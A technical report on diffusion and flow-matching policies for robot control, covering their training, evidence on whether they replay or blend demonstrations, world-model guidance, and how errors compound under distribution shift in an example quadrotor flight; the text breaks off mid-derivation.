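# How well diffusion control policies generalise from simulation to wind, sensor noise and moving obstacles

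## Diffusion policies and the changes they meet after training

A diffusion policy is a robot controller that starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step until they become the robot's next actions, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for camera-guided robot arms, and other groups have since used it on flying robots. The controller learns from a finite record of earlier behaviour. Engineers often produce that record in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and then run the policy on a real machine, which has imperfect sensors and encounters gusts and moving people. Generalisation is how well the policy maintains its performance after that move.

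In robotics, a policy is the rule that maps a robot's observations to its actions. The most direct way to learn one from examples is behaviour cloning, in which an expert (a human operator or a planning program) is recorded doing the task and a neural network is trained by supervised learning to reproduce the expert's action for each recorded observation. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) calls the simplest version a regression policy. Its training minimises the average of $\lVert \pi_\theta(o)-a\rVert^2$, where $o$ is an observation, $a$ is the expert's action and $\pi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$.

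Training a policy with squared error pushes it towards the average of the demonstrated actions. If half the demonstrations pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the pillar. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) calls this problem mode averaging. It was much of the original reason for using policies that sample from a distribution of actions.

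### The training loss and the denoising loop

A diffusion policy learns to recognise noise that someone has mixed into expert actions. In the notation of Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\rho_t A+\sigma_t\epsilon,\;O,\;t)\rVert^2 .$$

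Here $A$ is a short sequence of expert actions from the training data, and $O$ is the matching history of observations. The noise $\epsilon$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, with one value for each entry of $A$. The index $t$ is the noise level, not time. The fixed numbers $\rho_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the action sequence and how much noise go into the mixture at each level; at the highest level, the mixture is almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates $\epsilon$ from the mixture, the observations and the noise level. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the squared error over training examples, noise levels and noise draws.

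A guess at the noise is also a guess at the actions. Subtracting the predicted noise from a mixture $A^t$ and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean sequence, $\hat A=(A^t-\sigma_t\epsilon_\theta)/\rho_t$. At high noise levels that estimate is crude, so the policy approaches the answer gradually. It begins with pure noise and repeats

$$A^{t-1}=\alpha_t\left(A^t-\gamma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(A^t,O,t)\right)+\eta_t z ,$$

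where $z$ is fresh random noise and the constants $\alpha_t$, $\gamma_t$ and $\eta_t$ come from the noise schedule. When $t$ reaches zero, $A^0$ is the sequence of actions for the robot. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but needed only 10 denoising steps at run time, thanks to a sampler that skips levels, and one pass took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The observations $O$ stay fixed throughout. However many denoising steps the loop contains, none of them brings in a new measurement.

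On 15 tasks from four benchmarks, the 2023 diffusion policies beat the best earlier method by a relative average of 46.9%. The reason is disputed. Chi and colleagues pointed to the policies' ability to learn several ways of doing a task. In a block-pushing task, their policy went left and right about equally often from a symmetric starting point. Pan and colleagues tested flow-matching policies, a closely related method, on the same task and found a single cluster of actions at the symmetric state. When they gave regression policies the same network architectures, the two methods performed about equally well on most of 28 benchmarks, with gaps mainly in high-precision tasks. Some of the early advantage therefore probably came from the networks and from predicting several actions at once.

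### Action chunks and a quadrotor example

The sequence $A$ is an action chunk, and the robot executes only part of it before the policy takes in new observations and predicts again. Chi and colleagues gave most of their policies the two latest observations, predicted 16 actions and executed 8. Executing several actions before predicting again keeps the robot from switching between a left-hand and a right-hand plan at every step, but executing many delays its response to change. Eight steps worked best on most of their tasks. In one physical trial, they shifted the block while the robot was making fine adjustments, and the policy replanned to push from the opposite side.

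A chunk also contains a hidden forecast. Chi and colleagues show this with a linear system, $s_{h+1}=Fs_h+Ga_h+w_h$, where $s_h$ is the state at control step $h$, $a_h$ the action and $w_h$ random disturbance with zero mean. Suppose the expert always acts by the rule $a_h=-Ks_h$. The ideal prediction for the action $j$ steps ahead is then

$$a_{h+j}=-K(F-GK)^j s_h .$$

The matrices $F$ and $G$ do not appear in the immediate action, $j=0$, but they appear in every later one, because the policy has to predict where the robot will be by then. The action chunks of a policy trained in still air therefore encode how the robot responds in still air, even though nobody gave the policy a model of the dynamics. A steady wind would add a term that this prediction lacks.

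In an illustrative example, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to cross a cluttered hall. Its engineers train a diffusion policy by behaviour cloning in a simulator with exact position readings, static obstacles and no wind. The policy issues position set-points at 10 Hz. It predicts 16 at a time, or 1.6 seconds of flight, and the drone executes 8 of them before the next observation, so observations are 0.8 seconds apart.

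A low-level controller still corrects the drone during those 0.8 seconds. This fast feedback loop compares the drone's measured motion with the set-points and adjusts the motors. *UMI-on-Air* (Gupta, Guo and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses such a controller on a flying robot arm to track the diffusion policy's chunk at 50 Hz. The controller can counter a gust, but it cannot choose a new route around an obstacle that has moved.

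*PILOT* (2026) describes a quadrotor planner that was trained by imitation learning in simulation, then flown on a real quadrotor without further training (zero-shot transfer). It flew in one indoor space and at two outdoor sites, including a route of about 15 metres through trees. These flights show that such a transfer can work, but the distances and conditions were too limited to give a failure rate.

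### Flow matching and guidance

Flow-matching policies also turn noise into action chunks, but by a more direct path. Training draws a noise sample $z$ and an expert action $a$, then forms the point $I_t=ta+(1-t)z$ on the straight line between them, where $t$ runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished action. A network learns to predict the velocity $a-z$ from that point and the observation. At run time the policy starts at a random $z$ and follows the learned velocity field to $t=1$, with no further randomness. This often takes few steps. Pan and colleagues used nine, whereas Nahim and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 100 network evaluations per action for diffusion policies. Flow matching changes how the policy samples, but not the demonstrations or the range of conditions they cover.

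Designers can also steer a finished policy without retraining it. In guidance, they write down a cost $J$ that is high for unwanted chunks, such as those passing close to an obstacle, and add a small downhill step on that cost to each denoising step. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies*, give the general form, here with the gradient written out:

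$$A^{t-1}=A^{t-1}_{\text{base}}-\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat A}\,J(\hat A;\,O,\,\mathcal{B}) .$$

Here $A^{t-1}_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary result of the denoising step, $\hat A$ is the current estimate of the clean chunk, $\mathcal{B}$ describes the obstacles and $\lambda$ is the strength of the steering. Gupta and colleagues use a variant for their flying arm. Their cost function measures how badly the low-level controller would track the proposed motion, and they apply its gradient to the noisy chunk, more strongly as the noise falls. Guidance can require little extra computation; *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) presents a method that adds 2.5 milliseconds per chunk.

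Results depend heavily on how the gradient reaches the actions. Wang and colleagues trained their policy to output displacements, which are added up to give each predicted position, and they passed every obstacle's gradient back to all the displacements in that sum. On a real arm, with static obstacles absent from training, this method had 105 collision-free successes in 140 trials. A method that corrected each predicted position separately had 8, but it also used absolute positions as actions, which may account for some of the gap. Neither method can steer around an obstacle missing from $\mathcal{B}$.

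### Where changes enter the control loop

In each cycle of the control loop, a sensor measures the state of the world, the policy turns the reading into a chunk of actions, and the robot acts on the chunk, which leads to a new state. *Stable-BC* (2024), a paper on behaviour cloning, splits the state into the robot's own state $x$, which follows dynamics $f(x,u)$ under a command $u$, and the state of the surroundings $y$, which follows dynamics $g(x,y,u)$. With this split, distribution shift, meaning any difference between training and operating conditions, can enter the loop at four points.

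| Shift | What differs from training | In the quadrotor example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics shift | The robot's next state after the same state and command | Wind carries the drone away from its set-point |
| Observation shift | The sensor reading for the same state | The position estimate is 20 cm off |
| Scene shift | The surroundings, or the way they move | A person walks across the hall |
| Policy-induced shift | The states that the robot reaches through the policy's own errors | The drone drifts into a corner that no expert flight crossed |

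The dynamics $f$ that the policy acts on include the low-level controller. A controller that rejects most of a gust also removes most of the dynamics shift, so wind that is harmless to one drone can be serious for another running the same policy.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts slightly differently. It defines a shift by the mechanism that changes and treats unfamiliar states reached after the start as a consequence of something else, so policy-induced shift does not count as a shift under its definition. This report still gives policy-induced shift a separate row because it can ruin a flight even when wind, sensors and obstacles all match the simulator exactly. Under the paper's definition, obstacles that move by the same fixed rule in training and in operation cause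 no shift, but a change in that rule does. The quadrotor's training obstacles never moved, so any obstacle motion is a change of rule.

Shifts can also mask one another. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time during training and 30% of the time afterwards, but its camera now gives a mirrored image, so it still reads "left" 70% of the time. Nothing looks unusual until the agent acts and the image moves the wrong way.

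### What a low training loss covers

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, supply a way to state the problem exactly. They let an environment $E$ stand for everything external to the robot, wind gusts and clutter included, and write $C_E(\pi)$ for the cost, between 0 and 1, of running policy $\pi$ in it. Let $P$ be the distribution of environments in training and $Q$ the distribution in deployment. The expected costs are

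$$C_P(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\,[C_E(\pi)],\qquad C_Q(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim Q}\,[C_E(\pi)] .$$

If a crash has a cost of 1 and a safe arrival a cost of 0, $C_Q$ is the probability of a crash in deployment. A diffusion policy samples its actions, so $C_Q$ also averages over those random draws. Farid and colleagues call $Q$ out-of-distribution (OOD) only when $C_Q(\pi)$ exceeds $C_P(\pi)$, which excludes harmless changes such as new wall paint. The term more commonly covers any condition outside the range of the training data.

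Now set the training loss beside the deployment cost. Write $\ell_\theta(O,A)$ for the squared noise-prediction error on one example, $\pi^\star$ for the expert and $c(\tau)$ for the cost of a whole flight $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(O,A)\sim\pi^\star\text{ in }E}\,[\ell_\theta(O,A)],$$

$$C_Q(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta\text{ in }E}\,[c(\tau)] .$$

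The training loss averages over environments from $P$, in practice a finite sample of them, and over states that the expert reached. The deployment cost uses environments from $Q$ instead, with the policy in control. If the drone is half a metre to the left of every recorded flight, the loss contains no term for that position, so two networks with the same training loss can command opposite turns there.

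This is the reason for keeping two kinds of error apart, which Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, define for a robot whose dynamics do not change. On-expert error measures how far the learned policy's actions $\hat u_h$ lie from the expert's on states $x_h$ that the expert visits. Execution error compares what happens when each of them is in control for the whole task. In the simplest version,

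$$R_{\text{expert}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\lVert\hat u_h-\pi^\star(x_h)\rVert,\qquad R_{\text{exec}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\text{cost}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[\text{cost}],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. For some simple classes of policy the second error can exceed the first by a factor that grows exponentially with $H$.

Changed environments come on top of that. The difference between the policy's cost in deployment and the expert's cost in training splits into two parts:

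$$C_Q(\pi)-C_P(\pi^\star)=\underbrace{C_P(\pi)-C_P(\pi^\star)}_{\text{execution error in training conditions}}+\underbrace{C_Q(\pi)-C_P(\pi)}_{\text{effect of new conditions}} .$$

Engineers can estimate the first part by running the policy in the original simulator. Estimating the second requires environments from $Q$, and its size must be interpreted carefully because strong wind raises the expert's cost too. Comparing $C_Q(\pi)$ with $C_Q(\pi^\star)$, the expert's cost in the same wind, distinguishes poor generalisation from a task that has become harder for any pilot.

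## What a diffusion policy does with an observation it has not seen

A diffusion policy produces a chunk of actions for any observation, even one unlike everything in its training data. The training loss does not cover such an observation, so the chunk depends on how the network generalises. There are two main accounts of how it does this. In one, the policy matches the new observation to a similar training observation and replays the actions recorded with it. In the other, repeated denoising moves the output towards actions that resemble the expert's but need not copy any recorded sequence. The difference matters when an object lies between two positions in the training data, because a replayed action suits one of those positions, while an action that blends the two recorded ones might suit the new position.

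### Replaying recorded actions

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that diffusion policies seem to need overfitting, which harms performance in most of machine learning. Engineers typically train these policies on only 50 to 200 demonstrations, with networks of more than 100 million parameters, and continue long after the loss on held-out data has begun to rise. When the researchers held back a third of a dataset, the loss on that third reached its minimum at about training step 650, but the policy still could not reproduce the demonstrations it had trained on.

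The loss function itself favours replay when data are scarce. On a finite training set, the noise prediction that minimises the loss corresponds to this estimate of the clean chunk:

$$\hat A(A^t,O)=\sum_i w_i A_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert A^t-\rho_t A_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

The sum runs over the training chunks $A_i$ recorded with observation $O$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. As the noise level falls, $\sigma_t$ shrinks and nearly all the weight moves to the chunk closest to the current mixture. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so the sum usually contains a single chunk, and a perfectly trained network would return it. If $O$ is not in the training set, the sum is empty, and the output depends on which training observations the network encodes similarly.

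In a toy problem illustrating the role of data density, He and colleagues trained denoising networks to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters, trained on 20 points, generated almost exactly those 20 points. With 100,000 training points, a network of the same size filled in the whole outline. On an ellipse, a large network with few training points still filled in short stretches where the points were close together.

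Their main experiment used a real robot arm that had to grasp a cup. They trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position, with the positions spread evenly over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. A fixed camera and a wrist camera supplied the images. They then tested four kinds of change:

- They placed the cup between training positions.
- They moved the cup slowly across the empty square, from one training position to another.
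- They moved the cup slowly from a training position out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left the cup at a training position and added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

To tell replay from blending, they compared each action sequence that the policy produced, $\tau^{(r)}$, with the closest training sequence $\tau^{(1)}$ and the second closest $\tau^{(2)}$:

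$$S=1-\frac{s(\tau^{(r)},\tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)},\tau^{(2)})}.$$

Here $s$ is the average distance between matching points on two sequences. An exact replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two training sequences scores 0.5. The score measures only resemblance, so a useless motion can score 1 if it copies a demonstration exactly.

In all four tests the policy reproduced one of the training sequences almost exactly. With the cup between several training positions, it replayed the grasp for one of them. With distracting objects in view, it tended to replay one or two particular sequences. Given the pictures of a cat and a dog, it also replayed a recorded grasp.

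If a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should perform about as well. He and colleagues built one that encodes the camera images as a short vector, finds the most similar vector from the training data and plays back the actions stored with it. Both policies completed every grasp from the training positions. The lookup table took about 0.009 seconds to choose its actions and used 45.5 MB of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 GB. The lookup table can also raise a warning when no stored vector is similar enough. The encoder was important, since a cruder table that compared raw pixels completed only 63.3% of the grasps.

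The evidence for replay is strong, but it comes from a single task with few demonstrations and only one example per position. A policy that replays individual chunks can also still produce some new behaviour, because the robot takes a fresh observation after each chunk and so can combine pieces of several demonstrations in one long motion.

### Refining an action in several passes

The second account comes from simulation experiments with flow-matching policies. Pan and colleagues compared these policies with regression policies that had the same network architectures, and looked closely at the few of their 28 benchmarks where flow matching clearly did better. The clearest case was Tool-Hang, a manipulation task that requires very precise positioning. Averaged over three architectures, the flow-matching policies succeeded in 78% of trials and the regression policies in 58%.

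One possible reason was that the human demonstrators did the task in several ways, which regression averages together. To test this, Pan and colleagues recorded new training data from a trained flow-matching policy with its starting noise fixed at zero, so that it always gave the same action for the same observation. They kept only its successful runs. On these data the flow-matching policies succeeded in 72% of trials and the regression policies in 64%. The remaining 8-point gap cannot come from variation in the demonstrator's choices. The gap was 20 points with the human data, so such variation may explain part of the original difference, but the gap may also have shrunk because network-generated data are easier for regression to fit for other reasons.

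Pan and colleagues next removed parts of the flow-matching method to see which ones mattered. They ended up with a policy that makes only two passes through the network and uses no randomness at run time:

$$\hat a_0=\pi_\theta(o,\,0,\,0),\qquad \hat a=\pi_\theta(o,\;0.9\,\hat a_0,\;0.9).$$

The first pass predicts an action $\hat a_0$ from the observation alone. The second pass receives that prediction, scaled by 0.9, and returns a refined action. During training, the second pass receives a mixture of 90% expert action and 10% noise, and its target is the clean expert action, so it learns to correct small errors in its input.

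This two-pass policy succeeded in 80% of Tool-Hang trials. Removing the training noise lowered success to 54%, as did using a single pass. Removing the first pass's own training target lowered it to 42%. Pan and colleagues therefore credit the combination of training noise and repeated passes, each with its own target. Learning a full distribution of actions appears to matter least.

Flow matching with nine passes succeeded more often without fitting the expert's data more closely. With the same transformer network, regression had a validation loss of 0.063 and succeeded in 20% of Tool-Hang trials, while flow matching with nine passes had a higher loss of 0.080 and succeeded in 76%. With a convolutional network, going from one flow-matching pass to nine raised success from 36% to 58% but left the validation loss at 0.053. Validation loss measures error on states from expert demonstrations,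 so the gains probably come from states the expert did not visit.

Pan and colleagues call the property behind these gains manifold adherence: on an unfamiliar observation, the policy's action stays close to the kinds of action that the expert takes in similar states. To measure it, they add a small disturbance to an expert action and let the simulator carry the robot to a slightly different state. They find the $k$ nearest states in the training data, place the expert's actions there in the columns of a matrix $N$, and compute

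$$d(a)=\min_c\lVert a-Nc\rVert_2 .$$

Pan and colleagues measure the distance from the policy's action $a$ to the nearest linear combination of the neighbouring expert actions. Across 32 states in Tool-Hang, they report low values only for flow matching and the two-pass policy. They have no theory of why repeated passes have this effect.

An action can also have a low $d$ but be the wrong size. An expert action multiplied by ten has $d=0$, and so does an action vector of all zeros, because every entry of $c$ can be zero.

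A separate measurement supports the idea that the flow-matching policies behave more steadily near the training data than the regression policies do. Pan and colleagues disturbed the robot's action slightly and divided the largest resulting change in the policy's next output by the size of the disturbance. On Tool-Hang, the ratio averaged 1.41 for flow matching and 1.71 for regression. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, the averages were 0.45 and 0.90.

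### Testing the lookup account on a harder task

Pan and colleagues also tested the lookup account by running a nearest-neighbour policy on Tool-Hang. It succeeded in 12% of trials with chunks of 16 actions, its best setting, and never succeeded with single actions. They conclude that a lookup table may describe simple tasks, such as picking up a can, but cannot explain success on tasks that demand high precision.

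The result is evidence against lookup as a general explanation, but it is a weaker test of the version that He and colleagues proposed. Pan and colleagues' nearest-neighbour policy blended the actions of the five closest training states, whereas the table in the cup study replayed a single sequence chosen by a trained encoder. The raw-pixel version of the table showed how much depends on that choice. One group tested diffusion policies on a real arm and the other tested flow-matching policies in simulation, and neither applied its measure to the other's task.

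The two accounts are compatible if the outcome depends on how far apart the demonstrations are. The policy probably mostly replays demonstrations when they are far apart, as in the cup study, and partly blends them when they are close, as on the ellipse. He and colleagues expect larger datasets to move diffusion policies towards real generalisation, but they worked only with small datasets.

### Why a plausible action can be wrong

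Under either account, the robot tends to move smoothly and like the expert even when the observation is unfamiliar, but the motion may be wrong for the situation. In the cup study, He and colleagues tested the diffusion policy in seven altered scenes with the cup still at a training position. In two of them, the policy replayed the grasp for a different position.

The quadrotor in the cluttered hall shows how this can cause a crash. Suppose in one training flight a pillar stood 2 metres from the left wall, and the expert passed it on the right, 3 metres from the wall. In another flight the pillar stood 4 metres from the wall, and the expert passed it on the right, 5 metres from the wall. The real hall has a pillar 3 metres from the wall. If the policy replays the first flight, the drone hits the pillar. An equal blend of the two flights takes the drone past at 4 metres from the wall, with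 the same 1-metre clearance as in training.

Blending helps here only because the expert passed both pillars on the same side. If the expert had passed the second pillar on the left, also 3 metres from the wall, both recorded paths would lead into the new pillar, and so would every average of them. The safe path and the colliding paths are all combinations of expert actions, so each has $d=0$ when the two flights are the neighbours, and manifold adherence cannot distinguish between them.

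### How far success falls when the scene changes

In *ThinkWorld*, Kim, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly tested a diffusion policy as a baseline for their own robot model. They trained it on 45 to 100 demonstrations per task for a real two-armed robot. The altered trials had new colours, objects or surroundings, and some required movements that were not in the demonstrations.

| Task | Success in training conditions | Success in altered conditions |
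|---|---|---|
| Colour matching | 18 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Hanging cups | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Sorting objects | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

In total, successes fell from 31 of 60 to 13 of 60. The results do not show how much each change contributed to the drop, and the policy already performed poorly at sorting in training conditions.

Kim and colleagues' own model succeeded in all 60 trials in training conditions and 52 of 60 in altered ones. It also generates actions by flow matching, but combines this with a pretrained vision-language model and more than 4,000 hours of human and robot recordings. Generating actions from noise therefore does not in itself prevent generalisation. Broad pretraining is not always enough to achieve it, since MolmoAct2, another pretrained robot model in the comparison, succeeded in only 8 of 30 colour-matching trials in altered conditions, fewer than the diffusion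 policy.

The drop can be much steeper when an object moves during the task. In *Dreaming the Unseen*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten simulated MetaWorld benchmark tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. Partway through each trial, they moved an object 10 to 25 centimetres, out of the region covered in training. They compared their own Dream Diffusion Policy with DP3, a diffusion policy that receives the scene as a cloud of 3D points, and FlowPolicy, a flow-matching policy.

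| Policy | Objects in the training region | Object moved | Object moved, with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP3 | 92.3% | 0.8% | 23.9% |
| FlowPolicy | 94.2% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Dream Diffusion Policy | 93.0% | 1.3% | 73.8% |

Tracking means the system measures how far the object has moved and shifts the robot's hand by the same amount, so that their relative position is the same as in training. Even so, DP3 failed in most trials, probably because its input still showed the object and the hand in unfamiliar places.

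### Replacing or correcting observations with a world model

The Dream Diffusion Policy pairs a diffusion policy with a world model, a second network that predicts compressed future observations from recent observations and planned actions. The two networks train together and share the encoder that compresses the observations. If the real observation differs too much from the predicted one, the controller stops using the camera data. After the tracking step, the policy acts on the world model's predictions, which describe the task as if the object had never moved. Once the hand has grasped a displaced object, it can move back by the distance the object had moved and continue towards the original goal.

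The method therefore makes an unfamiliar situation resemble the policy's training data, and the policy then performs a motion it has already learned. This success fits the replay account well, because the tasks required no new kinds of action, only a suitable starting position and familiar inputs.

The 73.8% figure depends on ideal conditions. In the MetaWorld tests, Hu and colleagues took the exact displacement from the simulator, fixed the timing of the disturbance and the recovery in advance, and moved the simulated hand directly. The figure therefore measures how well the policy can act on predicted observations when tracking is perfect.

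Their tests on a real arm used a camera-based tracker. Over three tasks with ten trials each, the full method succeeded in 83.3% of trials after objects moved, compared with 3.3% for DP3 with tracking. But the method assumes that a displaced object comes to rest before the robot responds, and the whole system runs at 2 Hz. It does not solve the problem of obstacles that keep moving. The tasks were also quite predictable. With the objects in their usual region, the robot succeeded in 76.7% of trials without using any new camera data after the first chunk.

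An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, keep the real observations and use them to correct the world model. The world model predicts the state that a proposed action chunk would lead to, and guidance penalises the squared distance from that prediction to the nearest state in the expert data. This should steer the robot back towards familiar states.

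The difficulty is that the world model also learned from normal conditions, so its predictions can be wrong in exactly the situations where the policy needs help. An and colleagues correct it after every step without retraining. Let $q_h$ be the compressed observation at control step $h$, and let $f(q_h,A)$ be the world model's prediction for the next step. The method also keeps a running estimate $b_h$ of where the earlier corrected predictions would have put the robot. With the accumulated error $e_h=q_h-b_h$ and a gain $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the corrected prediction and the next estimate are

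$$\hat q_{h+1}=f(q_h,A)+\kappa e_h,\qquad b_{h+1}=b_h+\left[f(q_h,A)-q_h\right]+\kappa e_h .$$

Write $r_h=q_{h+1}-f(q_h,A)$ for the world model's own error in one step. Subtracting the second equation from $q_{h+1}$ gives

$$e_{h+1}=(1-\kappa)e_h+r_h .$$

If the world model makes the same error $r$ at every step, $e_h$ settles at $r/\kappa$. The correction $\kappa e_h$ then equals $r$, and the corrected prediction is exact. If the error keeps changing, the correction removes only part of it. An and colleagues prove a bound on the accumulated error when the world model's errors are bounded and settle down over time. The bound applies to prediction accuracy and does not guarantee that the robot completes its task.

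They tested the method in simulation with diffusion policies on three tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. They trained the policies on a fifth of the official demonstrations, then changed the robot's starting state for the tests. Success rose from 36% to 46% on Square, from 27% to 36% on Tool-Hang and from 34% to 60% on Transport. These gains also include the effect of a second change to the guidance, which gives more weight to the parts of the predicted state that the robot's actions can influence.

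Guidance with a corrected world model raised the average success rate over seven tasks from 40% to 52%. Four of the tasks came from a suite that changes lighting, backgrounds, object layouts and sensor noise. Guidance with an uncorrected world model reached 43%, and retraining the policy on a mixture of expert data and recorded runs, including failed ones, reduced success to 32%. The correction cut the world model's prediction error by up to 76.4%, but nearly half of the trials in altered conditions still failed. This may be partly because the guidance steers the robot toward the nearest state in the expert data, which helps only if one of those states leads to success from the robot's new position.

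## How small errors grow over a flight or a task

Policy-induced shift can start with a small mistake that moves the robot off the expert's path. The next action may then be worse and move it further away. Researchers call this compounding error, and it can make execution error far larger than on-expert error. Over a task, the error can grow quadratically, exponentially or hardly at all, depending mainly on how the robot itself responds to a disturbance.

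### Discrete actions and the quadratic bound

The simplest case is a task with a finite number of states and actions, such as moving between the squares of a grid. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in states the expert visits, and each of the task's $H$ steps adds at most 1 to the loss if the policy is off course. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the policy's expected loss relative to the expert is at most of the order of $\min\{H,\varepsilon H^2\}$.

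Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The first mistake comes at step $h$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{h-1}$. In the worst case the robot never gets back on course and loses that step and all later ones. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{h-1}(H-h+1)\;\le\;\min\{H,\;\varepsilon H^2\}.$$

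With $\varepsilon=0.001$, a 100-step task loses 4.9 steps on average and a 200-step task loses 18.8. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps to lose after it.

Rajaraman and colleagues showed that no learning method can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case. With $N$ recorded runs of a deterministic expert and $|\mathcal S|$ possible states, behaviour cloning loses at most on the order of $|\mathcal S|H^2/N$. Every other method loses at least that much on some task, up to a constant factor. These hard tasks contain states that appear in none of the recorded runs. The learner has to guess in those states because it knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads.

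This lower bound holds even if the learner can consult the expert during its own runs. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, is the best-known method that does this. The learned policy controls the robot, the expert supplies the correct actions for the states it reaches, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, note that DAgger reduces the growth in error from quadratic to linear. The two results are compatible because the linear bound requires that the expert can recover from a mistake with limited loss of performance, which it cannot do in the hard tasks.

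Knowing the dynamics also helps. Rajaraman and colleagues built a method that uses exact knowledge of where each action leads, and its loss grows no faster than $H^{3/2}$. A robot that learns only from recordings lacks that knowledge.

These results are based on how often a policy takes a wrong action, which makes little sense for a drone whose set-points are real numbers, because a learned policy almost never reproduces a real number exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner can fit a function to an average error of about $1/n$ from $n$ noise-free samples, yet its output is still at least slightly wrong at almost every new input. This makes $\varepsilon=1$, so the quadratic bound guarantees nothing. For continuous actions, the important quantity is how far a small error eventually moves the robot off course.

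### Incremental stability

A small error does little harm if the robot damps deviations. Let the robot follow $x_{h+1}=f(x_h,u_h)$, where $x_h$ is its state and $u_h$ the command at step $h$. Run it twice, with slightly different starting states and commands, and mark the second run with a prime. The system is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if there are constants $C\ge 1$ and $0<\rho<1$ such that every pair of runs satisfies

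$$\lVert x_{h+1}-x'_{h+1}\rVert\le C\rho^{h}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{h}C\rho^{h-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert .$$

This means the effect of any difference in starting state or command fades exponentially with time. If two runs start together and their commands always differ by $\delta$, they end up at most $C\delta/(1-\rho)$ apart. With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, a permanent command error of 1 cm causes a deviation of at most 10 cm, however long the flight.

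Stability can describe the robot alone, with commands fixed in advance (open loop), or the robot together with a policy that reacts to its state (closed loop). A quadrotor that receives raw rotor thrusts is unstable in open loop because a slight tilt accelerates it sideways. With a low-level controller that tracks position set-points, the same quadrotor can be stable in open loop. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about robot arms that follow position commands.

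If the robot and the learned policy are stable together, errors do not compound much. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the execution error is then at most $C(2+L)/(1-\rho)$ times the on-expert error, where $L$ is the limit on how quickly the policy's action can change with the state. This factor does not depend on the task length. But a low on-expert error does not ensure that the learned policy keeps the robot stable.

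### One millimetre becomes 13 centimetres

Consider the sideways offset $x$ of a drone from its planned line. With its low-level controller, the drone follows

$$x_{h+1}=0.9\,x_h+u_h ,$$

so an offset shrinks by 10% per step if the policy leaves it alone. Every expert flight stays exactly on the line, so the recordings contain only $x=0$ and $u=0$ along this axis. Suppose the learned policy applies $u=0.15x$. This is the wrong response to an offset, but it gives the correct command at $x=0$, so the on-expert error is zero.

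If the policy takes a new observation at every step, the offset follows $x_{h+1}=1.05\,x_h$. An initial offset of 1 mm grows to $1.05^{100}\approx 131$ mm in 100 steps. Without any command, it would have shrunk to less than 0.0001 mm.

Both the drone and the expert were stable here. The error grew because of feedback between the drone and a slightly wrong policy. More flights along the same line would not correct the policy, because they would all have $x=0$.

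### Two robots that look the same in the data

Simchowitz and colleagues show that a policy cannot always stop errors from growing by making no correction in directions that the data do not cover. They construct two robots that behave identically in the expert recordings but need conflicting corrections elsewhere. The learner does not know the dynamics, but the other assumptions favour it. The dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, the recordings contain no noise, and each robot is incrementally stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

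At its core, the construction has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. Near the origin, the recordings show how the expert responds to $q$, but $p$ is always zero. In the first robot, a coupling between the coordinates keeps $p$ from growing. The expert's response to $q$ cancels part of that coupling, and a learner that copies the response cancels it too. From then on $p$ evolves separately. If the learner's command adds $a\,p$ to the next value of $p$, the two robots follow

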